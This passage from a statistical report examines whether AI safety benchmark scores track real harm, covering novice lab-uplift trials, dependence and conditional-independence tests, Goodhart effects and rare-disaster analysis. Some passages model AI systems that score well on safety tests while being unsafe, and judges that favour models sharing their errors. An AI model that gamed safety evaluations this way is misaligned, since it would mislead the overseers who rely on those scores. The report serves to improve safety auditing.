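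Other measures in the trial favoured AI. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The trial is therefore compatible with a moderate benefit, but hardly with one as large as the computer-based study found. At a starting accuracy of 5%, that study's interval corresponds to a ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the trial's interval.

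The studies differ in their participants and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the laboratory alone. Part of the gap may come from how novices use AI. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more were not significantly more successful. Even on the computer-based problems, AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

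Experts did not predict the laboratory results well either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. People with a strong forecasting record were the closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the completion rate.

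### Would a practical bottleneck create a threshold?

If AI advice helps novices with written tasks but not with lab work, the relation between benchmark score and danger might have a threshold, with no change in danger until models reach some level of ability. How likely this is depends on what limited the novices in the lab.

Suppose hands-on skill limits who can finish the task, and only one novice in ten can do the physical work, however good the instructions are. Better advice can then raise the completion rate to 10% at most. Benchmark scores could keep rising after that, but hazard would not increase at any higher score unless AI also taught the physical skills or robots took over the work.

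If bad advice is the bottleneck, completion rates could rise steeply as models improve. A project with five steps, each of which succeeds half the time, succeeds 3% of the time. Raising each step's success rate from 50% to 60% increases the project's success rate to only 8%, but raising it from 80% to 90% increases the project's rate from 33% to 59%. The curve has no sharp threshold, though it might appear to have one if most existing models were on the flat part. Because the curve always rises, Spearman's coefficient would detect the relationship as well as a nonlinear test would, if the panel included models from the steep part.

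A reanalysis of the trial from November 2026 at least partly supports the second explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examined the AI group's laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which implied that about four in five of them failed at the bench. But many asked for several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

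If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models often gave wrong advice and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed were more cautious. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

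The reanalysis examines newer models' advice on one task and has no new participants, so it can't show how completion changes as models improve. The original trial can't show this either. Its participants could switch freely between models from three developers, so it compares having no AI with having a collection of mid-2025 models. Those two points on the curve can't distinguish a straight line from a threshold or a hump.

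An essay published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run in between. The essay's author, who helped to run the laboratory trial, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million. Five years of trials at that pace would provide ten results, and with ten results Pearson's coefficient would be significant only if it was at least 0.63. Each result would also be about as uncertain as the first unless the trials were larger.

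Testing several models in the same trial could trace the curve sooner. The METR essay notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple, but each model would need its own group of participants. If 6.6% of the control group completed the task, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Counting the intermediate steps each person completes would require fewer participants, since nearly everyone would contribute some information.

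## Does finding dependence validate the benchmark?

Suppose an auditor has enough models, a good measure of harm, and a distance correlation with a permutation p-value of 0.001. That result is strong evidence against the claim that the benchmark's scores carry no information about hazard. If they carried none, score and hazard would be independent, and a coefficient at least this high would turn up in about one in a thousand audits.

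When score and hazard are dependent, the score is also useful to someone, whatever the shape of the relation, because knowing that a model scored in some range changes the probability of some level of harm. For example, 10% of all models might exceed a certain level of harm, but 30% of those that score between 60 and 70. An insurer who bases every developer's premium on the 10% will lose money on models in that range, while a competitor who uses the scores to set premiums will avoid that loss.

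A linear check would lose some of this information. An auditor with 50 cases might keep a score only if its Pearson correlation with harm was significant. In the simulations by Karch and colleagues, that auditor would usually have discarded a score that could predict nearly half the variation in harm through a fitted curve. An auditor who tested for dependence with distance correlation instead would usually have kept it.

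This is a good argument for running the test, but a safety benchmark can pass it very easily. Newer language models differ from older ones in so many ways that almost any two of their properties are related. Scores on a spelling test would probably be dependent on hazard across models from several years, and with enough models the result would be significant. Nobody would use the spelling test to decide which model is safe to release. To validate a safety benchmark, an auditor has to rule out explanations that would also account for the spelling test's result.

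### Dependence in the wrong direction

As shown earlier, distance correlation stays the same if the safest-looking models do the most harm. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), a study of classroom teaching, shows how much this can matter. Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in the United States. The models rated each lesson on seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher managed behaviour or corrected pupils' mistakes. The lessons came from a research project that followed about 350 teachers in four school districts. Trained observers had already rated videos of them, and the project had estimated each teacher's "value added", meaning how much more the pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

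Hardy and Kim used the bias-corrected squared distance correlation to test whether raters' scores were related at all, and a different statistic for their other question. The models' ratings were much more strongly related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Even when two models rated different aspects of a lesson, their scores tended to be more strongly related than the experts' were.

To check the quality of the ratings, Hardy and Kim switched to Kendall's coefficient to compare each model's ranking of the lessons with the experts' ranking and with how much the pupils had learned. The models that agreed best with the experts did not agree better with learning, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Someone who used such a model to identify good teaching would have tended to pick classes that learned less.

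Distance correlation could not have revealed the problem because it does not show the direction of a relationship. For normally distributed data, Kendall coefficients of 0.2 and −0.2 both correspond to a distance correlation of about 0.28. An auditor who reported only that figure would have given the same result for a harmful rating as for a helpful one.

Combining models did not help. Hardy and Kim tried two methods, weighting the models by their scores on a benchmark of teaching knowledge and keeping only the cases in which three models all agreed. Both often made the relation to learning worse. Agreement between models is the same sort of evidence as agreement between two safety benchmarks, and here the models agreed because they shared an error.

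The negative results should be read with some caution. Value-added estimates are noisy, and each covers a teacher's whole year, while a transcript covers part of one lesson. This noise pulls Kendall's coefficient towards zero but would not by itself make it negative. However, all the models rated the same lessons in similar ways, so a chance negative relation in this sample would have appeared for many of them. Negative coefficients from several models are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

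Hardy and Kim also broke down the variation in the squared gap between the models' ratings and the pupils' progress by source. They conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only about 15% of it. The estimate for prompts alone is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from 0% to 58%, so prompting could still have a large effect. Most of the remaining variation depended on how particular models and prompts handled particular transcripts.

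*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) also applied distance correlation to language models, but it measured no outcome outside the test. In the study, 21 models answered questions from the 57 subject exams in MMLU. Each model then had to argue against its own answer and give a final answer that took the objection into account. Distance correlation showed only a weak relation between a model's first-answer accuracy and how often it produced an opposing answer. First and final accuracy were more strongly related, though not linearly.

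These results describe how the parts of one test relate to each other. Some of the dependence also comes from arithmetic, because Abbasloo compares first accuracy with the change from first to final accuracy, which is calculated from first accuracy. A safety audit could make the same mistake by comparing a benchmark score with a risk rating that already includes the score.

### When something else drives both

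Even a relation in the right direction can arise because a third variable, such as general capability or release date, affects both score and hazard. For example, if developers get better every year at passing safety tests and, separately, at blocking misuse, scores will rise and hazard will fall over time, even if the two are unrelated among models released in the same year.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the score is for. An insurer with a portfolio of old and new models can still use it to predict claims, since a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. But the release date would predict them just as well and is free to look up. The score would not help a customer choose between two models released in the same month.

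A shared grader can produce dependence even when behaviour on the test is unrelated to harm in use. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models from six families. They estimated each model's chance of failing a question of a given difficulty, with difficulty measured by the share of other models that failed the question. If two models fail independently at each level of difficulty, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. Many pairs failed together more often than that, including on easy questions.

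The more errors a judge shared with the model it was judging, the more often it endorsed that model's wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.51 on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. Shared training is one explanation, but the analysis represents difficulty as a single number. Two models that are both weak in chemistry would also fail together more often than that number would predict, even if their developers had nothing in common.

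If the same judge grades the benchmark and the real conversations, leniency towards some models will raise their scores and lower their measured hazard. In a hypothetical example, true score and true hazard are unrelated and equally variable, and the judge's leniency is added to the score and subtracted from the hazard. If the standard deviation of leniency is half that of the true values, measured score and measured hazard have a correlation of −0.2. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is −0.5, and an audit of 30 models would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant link between the benchmark and harm, even though true score and true hazard are unrelated.

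### Partial distance correlation

The usual remedy is to test for conditional independence, which means checking whether score and hazard are still related among models with the same capability. Székely and Rizzo's partial distance correlation is an attempt to extend partial correlation to distances.

It starts from three tables of centred distances between models, one each for score, hazard and capability. From the score table, the analyst subtracts the multiple of the capability table that fits it best, and does the same with the hazard table. The coefficient measures how well the two remainders match. There is a shortcut that avoids computing the remainders:

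R*(X, Y; Z) = (R_XY − R_XZ · R_YZ) / √[(1 − R_XZ²)(1 − R_YZ²)]

Each R on the right is a bias-corrected squared distance correlation, and Z is capability. The formula is the same as the one for ordinary partial correlation, except that these R terms replace the ordinary correlations.

The partial distance correlation can be nonzero even when score and hazard are conditionally independent. Székely and Rizzo show this with an example in which X and Y each equal Z plus their own independent noise, where Z and both noise terms are normally distributed with equal variance. Once Z is known, X contains no information about Y. The ordinary partial correlation is correctly zero, but R_XY is 0.2062 and R_XZ and R_YZ are both 0.4319, so the partial distance correlation is 0.024. A large enough sample would make even this tiny value statistically significant. They also give an example of the opposite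 error, in which the partial distance correlation is exactly zero although X and Y remain dependent given Z.

The simulations by Kontemeniotis and colleagues, in which this test raised too many false alarms, also included a real relationship for it to detect. Two unrelated quantities both affected a third, so the first two were related among cases with the same value of the third. The test detected this relationship at most 6% of the time, barely above its intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

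That last situation is common in audits because developers decide which models to release. Suppose that across all the models a company trains, benchmark score is unrelated to true safety, and the company releases a model only if the sum of its score and its true safety (as measured by expert testers) is above average. If both are normally distributed with equal spread, their correlation among the released models is −0.47. A low-scoring model is released only if the testers found it very safe, so released models with higher scores are less safe on average. An auditor who can study only released models would find strong dependence created by the company's release rule.

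### Kernel tests and their false alarms

Kernel methods have a more principled version of the adjustment. The kernel conditional independence test, or KCI, extends HSIC. Where HSIC subtracts the average of each feature over all models, KCI subtracts the average expected at each model's capability, which it estimates with a flexible regression. Then it computes

KCI = Σ c_ij · s_ij · h_ij / (n(n − 1))

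over all pairs of different models i and j. Here c_ij is the similarity of the two models in capability, s_ij is the similarity of what remains of their score features after the regression, and h_ij is the same for hazard. With suitable kernels, the population value is zero only under conditional independence.

The first term gives more weight to pairs of models with similar capability, so opposite trends among weak and strong models don't cancel each other out, as they can in pooled data.

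The regression is the weak point, because any part of capability's influence that it misses stays in both sets of remainders and makes score and hazard look related. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, identify these errors as the main reason KCI raises too many false alarms. They also find that choosing the capability kernel for better power tends to increase false alarms. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) points out that a valid measure needs only one of the two regressions, but adding the second, even an imperfect one, reduces the bias.

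He and colleagues prove that an auditor who knew the expected features at every capability exactly could run a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. They describe this test as highly conservative, but with Gaussian kernels it could not give a positive result in a typical audit. The statistic cannot exceed 4, and for 20 models at the 5% level their formula requires it to exceed about 12.7. A positive result is possible only with about 190 models or more.

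*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced KCI and tested it on simulated samples of 200 and 400 cases. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that the test's results are sensitive to the choice of kernel and bandwidth. It also lists computing time as a drawback, though that hardly matters for 20 models.

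### Why no test works in general

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of conditional independence can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous third variable, its chance of detecting any real conditional dependence is also at most 5%, whatever the sample size. The auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

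He et al. illustrate the theorem with an example. Suppose the thirtieth decimal place of a model's capability score affected both its safety score and its hazard. Once capability is known to 30 decimal places, the two are unrelated. But to anyone who doesn't know to check that decimal place, they seem strongly related, and capability seems irrelevant. For every conditionally dependent distribution, Shah and Peters construct a conditionally independent one that a given test can hardly distinguish from it. A test that avoids false alarms on the independent distribution must therefore miss the dependence in the other.

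Ordinary independence has no such problem, because shuffling one column gives a valid test that can still have high power.

Instead of controlling the false-alarm rate for all distributions at once, a test could meet a weaker guarantee, that the rate eventually settles at 5% for each conditionally independent distribution, however much data that takes. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that any test with this weaker guarantee still has power that never gets appreciably above 5% for some dependent distributions. It also notes that the proof sketch behind KCI's claim to such a guarantee is incorrect. But Sutherland also constructs a test that meets the weaker guarantee, has power above 5% in the long run for every dependent distribution, and eventually detects all dependence above a strength that the analyst chooses.

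According to He and colleagues, the theorem does not explain the failures people see in practice, since it relies on contrived distributions. It is reasonable to assume that hazard does not depend on minute differences in any quantity. If models with similar capability have similar distributions of score and hazard, the impossibility result no longer applies. But in a small panel the auditor sees only one score and one hazard at each level of capability, so the test's conclusion depends mostly on that similarity assumption.

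Sorting the models into bands of similar capability only partly adjusts for capability. In Székely and Rizzo's example, score and hazard each equal capability plus noise, so their correlation is 0.5 but should fall to zero after adjusting for capability. Splitting the models at the median capability leaves a pooled within-band correlation of 0.27, and using four equal-sized bands leaves 0.12. With four bands, a panel of 20 models would have five in each, and finer bands would soon contain too few models to compare.

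Bands work well when the third variable has only a few values, such as the year of release or the developer. The theorem doesn't apply to such variables, and an auditor can test for dependence within each group and combine the results if the groups are large enough.

For a continuous variable, Shah and Peters recommend a more modest test, the generalised covariance measure. The analyst predicts score and hazard separately from capability, using any regression method that suits the data, and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

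Running distance correlation on those prediction errors instead can fail, as an example from Shah and Peters shows. Let the score X and the hazard Y each equal capability Z times their own independent noise, so that both spread out more as capability moves away from average in either direction. X and Y are independent given Z, and their prediction errors are uncorrelated. But the squares of the errors have a correlation of 0.25, because both tend to be large when Z is far from zero. With enough data, distance correlation would detect this and wrongly indicate that score and hazard are linked even after accounting for capability.

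So the adjustment with the clearest guarantee goes back to covariance and can't detect humps or changes in spread. This limitation is less serious for validating a benchmark. If average hazard falls as the score rises at every level of capability, then by the identity given earlier, the covariance is negative at every level, and so is their average, which this test estimates.

The theorem also permits tests when the analyst knows how the score is distributed at each level of capability. A developer could arrange this experimentally by randomly assigning a different amount of safety training to each copy of one model, and then measure each copy's hazard. Any link between the assigned training and hazard then cannot come from capability or release date. Such a link would still not show that every way of raising the score reduces harm.

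### When the benchmark becomes a target

Developers who know that a benchmark matters will try to improve their scores on it, but only some of their changes will also make models safer in use. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A benchmark score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the model's true safety on the same scale and ξ is the difference between the score and true safety. If G and ξ are independent and the variance of ξ is a quarter of that of G, the correlation between M and G is 0.89. Now suppose that half of the developers, regardless of how safe their models are, train on the test, and that this raises their models' scores by two standard deviations of G without making the models any safer. The correlation falls to 0.67.

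If all the developers do it, the correlation goes back up to 0.89. Every model looks two standard deviations safer than it is, but adding the same amount to every score changes neither Pearson's coefficient nor distance correlation. A regulator who had set a minimum score before the training would let through models that should fail, even though the correlations in the validation study would be as high as before.

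El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of picking only the highest-scoring models depends mainly on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often it takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to discrepancies that depend on true safety.

| True safety | Discrepancy | Average true safety as selection gets stricter |
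|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of safety | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent of safety | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent of safety | Rises, then falls back to the average of all models |
| Exponential | Power law, largest for unsafe models | Falls to its lowest possible value |

If score and true safety are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% of models by score are on average 2.40 standard deviations safer than the mean, compared with 2.67 if selected on true safety directly. Among those top models, the correlation between score and safety is much weaker than 0.9, and it shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because safety keeps improving. They show that the same holds when safety and discrepancy are correlated, as long as safety varies more than the discrepancy does.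 An auditor who finds no dependence among the highest-scoring models therefore cannot conclude that selecting for high scores has stopped working.

Extreme discrepancies between score and true safety are far more common when the discrepancy follows a power law. If true safety is bounded, a model can reach an exceptionally high score only through an exceptionally large discrepancy, so choosing models by score favors errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that score and safety can even be negatively correlated among the top models. When both safety and discrepancy follow power laws, the one with the thicker tail determines whether the highest scores reflect safety or error.

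El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that, with a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of models than √(1/ρ² − 1) is counterproductive. That limit is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and probably too strict. Its derivation assumes that true safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but treats its variance as 1 when it is 1/12. In one of their own examples, with two power laws, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million.

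The last row of the table is the most worrying for safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the discrepancy be larger when true safety is low, as it might be if the least safe models were also the best at passing tests. Among models whose discrepancy exceeds m, average true safety is (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and b describes how quickly its tail thins out. With η = 1 and b = 3, models with a discrepancy above 10 have an average safety of 0.01, compared with 1 for all models. With b = 4, it is 0.001. The thinner tail makes the result worse here, though it would usually help, because only extremely unsafe models can then have a large discrepancy.

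This kind of outcome is possible even when score and safety are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true safety, but a thicker tail for less safe models. As selection gets stricter, the average safety of the selected models falls without limit. Because the discrepancy has mean zero at every level, it is uncorrelated with safety. If its standard deviation is a tenth of safety's, the correlation between score and safety before selection is 0.995.

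El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes shift towards whatever they have just watched. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure of user satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest measured satisfaction produced less than 2% of the highest actual satisfaction achieved by any setting. They say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but conclude that a mere correlation between measure and goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe.

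These theorems describe choosing among existing models. But training can produce kinds of models that were not in the auditor's panel, and no statistic computed on that panel covers them.

Real benchmark scores also cannot be extreme, since they usually stop at 100%, whereas harm has no such limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the measure is bounded and the goal isn't, the extreme discrepancies between them are the extreme failures of the goal. If a model scores 98% and then causes a catastrophe, the discrepancy is enormous, but the score doesn't reflect it.

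In the earlier example of rare disasters, a regulator who trusted the strong rank correlation and approved only the high-scoring half of the models would raise the share of approved models that cause a disaster from 0.5% to 1%.

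## Which analyses suit tail and threshold links?

The regulator in that example used a rank correlation for a decision that depended on the chance of a disaster. Choosing the analysis to fit the decision is safer. A company buying a model for routine work may care about average harm. An insurer that covers only large losses needs to know the chance of severe harm, and a regulator may want a minimum score for releasing a model.

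| What the user needs to know | Suitable analysis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is usually safer | Rank correlation | Hazard never changes direction as the score rises |
| Average harm at each score | Isotonic regression | Average hazard never rises with the score |
| Whether harm varies more at some scores | Breusch-Pagan test, quantile regression | The fitted lines have the right shape |
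| The chance of harm above a stated level | Logistic regression on exceedance | The log-odds of severe harm change linearly with the score |
| A minimum score for release | Threshold regression | Hazard changes abruptly at one score |

### When hazard falls steadily

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, give a practical reason for using Spearman's coefficient. People use benchmark scores to choose between models, so the models that rank high on the benchmark should also rank high on the task. However, the coefficient doesn't estimate how much harm to expect.

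Isotonic regression suits tail and threshold links. The analyst orders the models by score and, wherever hazard rises from one model to the next, replaces both values with their average. The analyst then keeps merging neighbouring groups in the same way until no rise remains. In the first table of this report, the hazards of 30, 34, 14, 24 and 8 become 32, 32, 19, 19 and 8. A buyer who accepts at most 20 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations would then require a score of 80.

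This curve explains 88% of the variance in hazard, compared with 62% for a straight line, but much of the difference comes from the curve's flexibility. Even when the hazards are shuffled, isotonic regression explains an average of 32% of the variance with five models and 14% with 20. Of the 120 possible orders of the five hazards, 11 let the curve fit at least as well as the observed order does, so the p-value is 0.09.

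Isotonic regression also hides violations of its monotonicity assumption. For the hump-shaped hazards of 4, 22, 28, 22 and 4, it gives fitted values of 19, 19, 19, 19 and 4, as if only the highest-scoring model were safe. Analysts should always plot the original points next to the fitted curve.

### When the spread changes

Pagan and Breusch (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*, developed a test for changing spread that needs only the residuals from an ordinary regression. The analyst fits a straight line to hazard and score, squares each model's distance from the line, and regresses those squares on the score. If the squares tend to rise or fall with the score, so does the spread of hazard. The line must describe average hazard correctly, because fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can also produce large residuals at one end of the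 score range.

The original test assumes normally distributed errors, which makes it unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose ten low-scoring and ten high-scoring models each have a 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise cause none. The spread of harm is then unrelated to the score. But about 17% of such panels contain exactly one disaster, which gives a test statistic of 10, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test therefore raises false alarms more than three times as often as it should.

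A later version by the economist Roger Koenker drops the normality assumption. Its statistic is the number of models multiplied by the share of variance that the second regression explains. In the same panels, the statistic is only 1.3. But this version has low power. In the earlier example, where only high scorers cause disasters, the statistic grows by roughly one with each disaster, so it takes about four disasters to reach significance. At a rate of 1%, that requires about 400 high-scoring models.

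To find out whether the worst outcomes are getting worse, which a significant result alone doesn't show, the analyst can use quantile regression. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe it as an extension of ordinary regression from averages to percentiles. It minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors. To fit the 90th percentile, for example, the analyst weights underpredictions nine times as heavily as overpredictions, which pushes the line up until about 10% of the points lie above it.

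The choice of percentile can reverse the conclusion. In the rare-disaster example, the 90th percentile of harm is 1 unit for low scorers and 0 for high scorers, but the 99.5th percentile is 1 unit for low scorers and 100 for high scorers. Estimating such an extreme percentile takes hundreds of models. With 20 models, even a line fitted to the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two most harmful models.

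### The chance of severe harm

For an insurer, it is often simpler to choose a level of harm and model the probability of exceeding it. The analyst records a 1 for each model whose harm exceeds the level and a 0 for each of the others, then fits a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the probability of an exceedance at score x. If b is negative, higher scores go with a lower chance of severe harm.

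With a level of 50 units, the exceedance rate in the rare-disaster example is 0% for low scorers and 1% for high scorers. This correctly shows that high scorers are the dangerous group, which neither Pearson's nor Spearman's coefficient did. But with a level of 0.5 units, the rates are 100% and 1%, so high scorers look safer. The analyst should therefore set the level before seeing the data and base it on the decision at hand, using, for example, the loss at which an insurance policy starts to pay.

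The chance of seeing at least one disaster among n independent high scorers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about n = 298. One disaster would show that high scorers can cause severe harm, but not that they are riskier than low scorers. If the two groups were equally large and equally risky, the probability that all k disasters came from the same group would be about 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which falls below 5% only when k is at least six. For an 80% chance of seeing six disasters, the auditor would need about 790 models in each group.

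Ordinary logistic regression also fails when one group has no events. The fit keeps improving as b grows, so b has no finite estimate. The analyst can instead fit a logistic regression that penalises extreme values of b, or compare the two counts with an exact test.

No panel has hundreds of unrelated models. An auditor could instead treat each customer's use of a model as one observation, but customers of the same model encounter the same flaws, so the design effect from the first section applies. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the skewed sample. This works only if the auditor can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

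### When nothing has happened yet

An auditor who sees no severe harm can still estimate an upper bound on its rate. If none occurs in n independent observations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they require the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, and warns that this limit can be much higher than the true rate.

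The rule is a good approximation for more than about 30 observations. For ten high-scoring models without a disaster, the exact limit is 26%. For 300, it is 1%. A 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm is an average of 1 unit, the same as the low scorers cause, so even 300 high-scoring models without a disaster would not show that high scorers cause less harm on average.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A less thorough search raises the limit, which doubles from 3/n to 6/n if a grader catches only half of all severe failures.

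Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, and concluded that any new kind had a rate below about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.4 per 100,000, but it assumes that the audit would detect even a single case.

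### Looking for a cut-off

A regulator can set a minimum score without any abrupt change in hazard, by deciding how much harm is acceptable and reading the score off a fitted curve. Threshold regression is for cases where hazard itself seems to change at some score. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, describe software that fits four shapes:

- **Step:** the outcome jumps at the cut-off and is flat on both sides.
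- **Hinge:** the outcome is flat up to the cut-off and slopes after it.
- **Segmented:** the slope changes at the cut-off.
- **Stegmented:** the outcome jumps and the slope changes.

The software tries many candidate cut-offs, fits an ordinary regression for each, and keeps the cut-off whose regression fits best. Fong and colleagues applied the hinge to 236 mothers with HIV, 79 of whom had passed the virus to their infants. Higher antibody activity went with a lower risk of transmission only above 7.4 on a logarithmic scale, but the 95% interval for that cut-off ran from 5.5 to 8.2. A regulator with a similarly uncertain cut-off for a benchmark would be safest using the upper end of the interval.

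The precision of the estimate depends on whether the chosen shape is right. If hazard jumps, the error in a step model's cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of AI models tested. If hazard changes gradually, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many AI models.

Testing whether a cut-off exists is harder than finding the best one, because some cut-off will look good even in random data. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) criticised cancer researchers for trying every possible cut-off in a tumour marker and reporting the smallest p-value. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 40%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 becomes about 0.05 when corrected for the search. In one study he checked, the correction changed a p-value from 0.022 to 0.29.

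Researchers still search for the cut-off that gives the best-looking result. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a gene's activity predicts survival with brain cancer. With the best-looking cut-off, patients with high activity appeared to die at 1.83 times the rate of the others (p = 0.004). The result was no longer significant after they corrected for the search, and the gene showed no consistent relation to survival across three groups of patients.

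Standard tests for a threshold fail because the cut-off has no true value when no threshold exists, as *Threshold Regression in Heterogeneous Panel Data with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2023) explains. The usual solution is to take the largest test statistic over all candidate cut-offs and compare it with the largest statistics from data simulated without a threshold.

For a small panel, an auditor can account for the search for a cut-off by repeating it for every shuffled arrangement of the data. In the first table of this report, the best step lies between scores of 75 and 80 and explains 71% of the variance in hazard. If the auditor had chosen that cut-off in advance, 24 of the 120 arrangements would fit at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.20. When the search is repeated for every arrangement, 40 fit at least as well, and the p-value is 0.33.

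A small p-value from this test would still not establish a threshold, because shuffling tests whether the variables are related at all, and a step function fits a steady slope fairly well. To test for a threshold, the analyst has to compare a segmented model with a straight line.

### Predicting models left out of the analysis

A fitted relation should also predict the hazard of models left out of the fit. This is a stricter test than any dependence coefficient, because the prediction has to get the direction and shape of the relation right, as well as the amount of harm. The prediction should also beat a simple baseline, or the benchmark adds nothing to what the user already knew.

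Gevers and Daelemans tested benchmarks of common sense this way, using 23 models from six families. They fitted a regression to five families and predicted the result of each model in the sixth, so that no prediction relied on data from a model's close relatives. Their baseline used only a model's size and its scores on three unrelated tests.

On a sarcasm task, accuracy correlated significantly with scores on several of the benchmarks. But the held-out R², the share of variance the predictions explain, was negative, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. On a task about characters' false beliefs, adding the benchmarks raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48. Gevers and Daelemans treat these results as descriptive because the study included only six families.

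When the outcome is a count of harmful events, likelihood is a better score than R². If a forecast gives each conversation a probability p of misbehaviour, and K of N conversations contain it, the loss is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest loss on average. Unlike a correlation, the loss rises when all the forecasts are too low by the same factor. OpenAI's deployment simulation did not beat a no-change baseline on this loss, despite its correlation of 0.91.

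A forecast of zero has an infinite loss if any event occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half an event to each count, so zero events in N conversations becomes a rate of 0.5/(N + 1).

Likelihood also gives common events more weight. If a forecast is half the true rate, the extra loss per conversation is about 0.19 times the true rate. The same twofold error therefore counts 100 times as much for a misbehaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times. An auditor worried about rare, severe misbehaviour should report the loss for each category or weight it by severity.

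Held-out scoring cannot make up for a shortage of events either. In the rare-disaster example, suppose the better forecast is 0% for low scorers and 1% for high scorers, and the baseline is 0.5% for everyone. On average, it would take about 430 low scorers and 430 high scorers before the data were 20 times as probable under the better forecast as under the baseline.

### From failure rates to deployment risk

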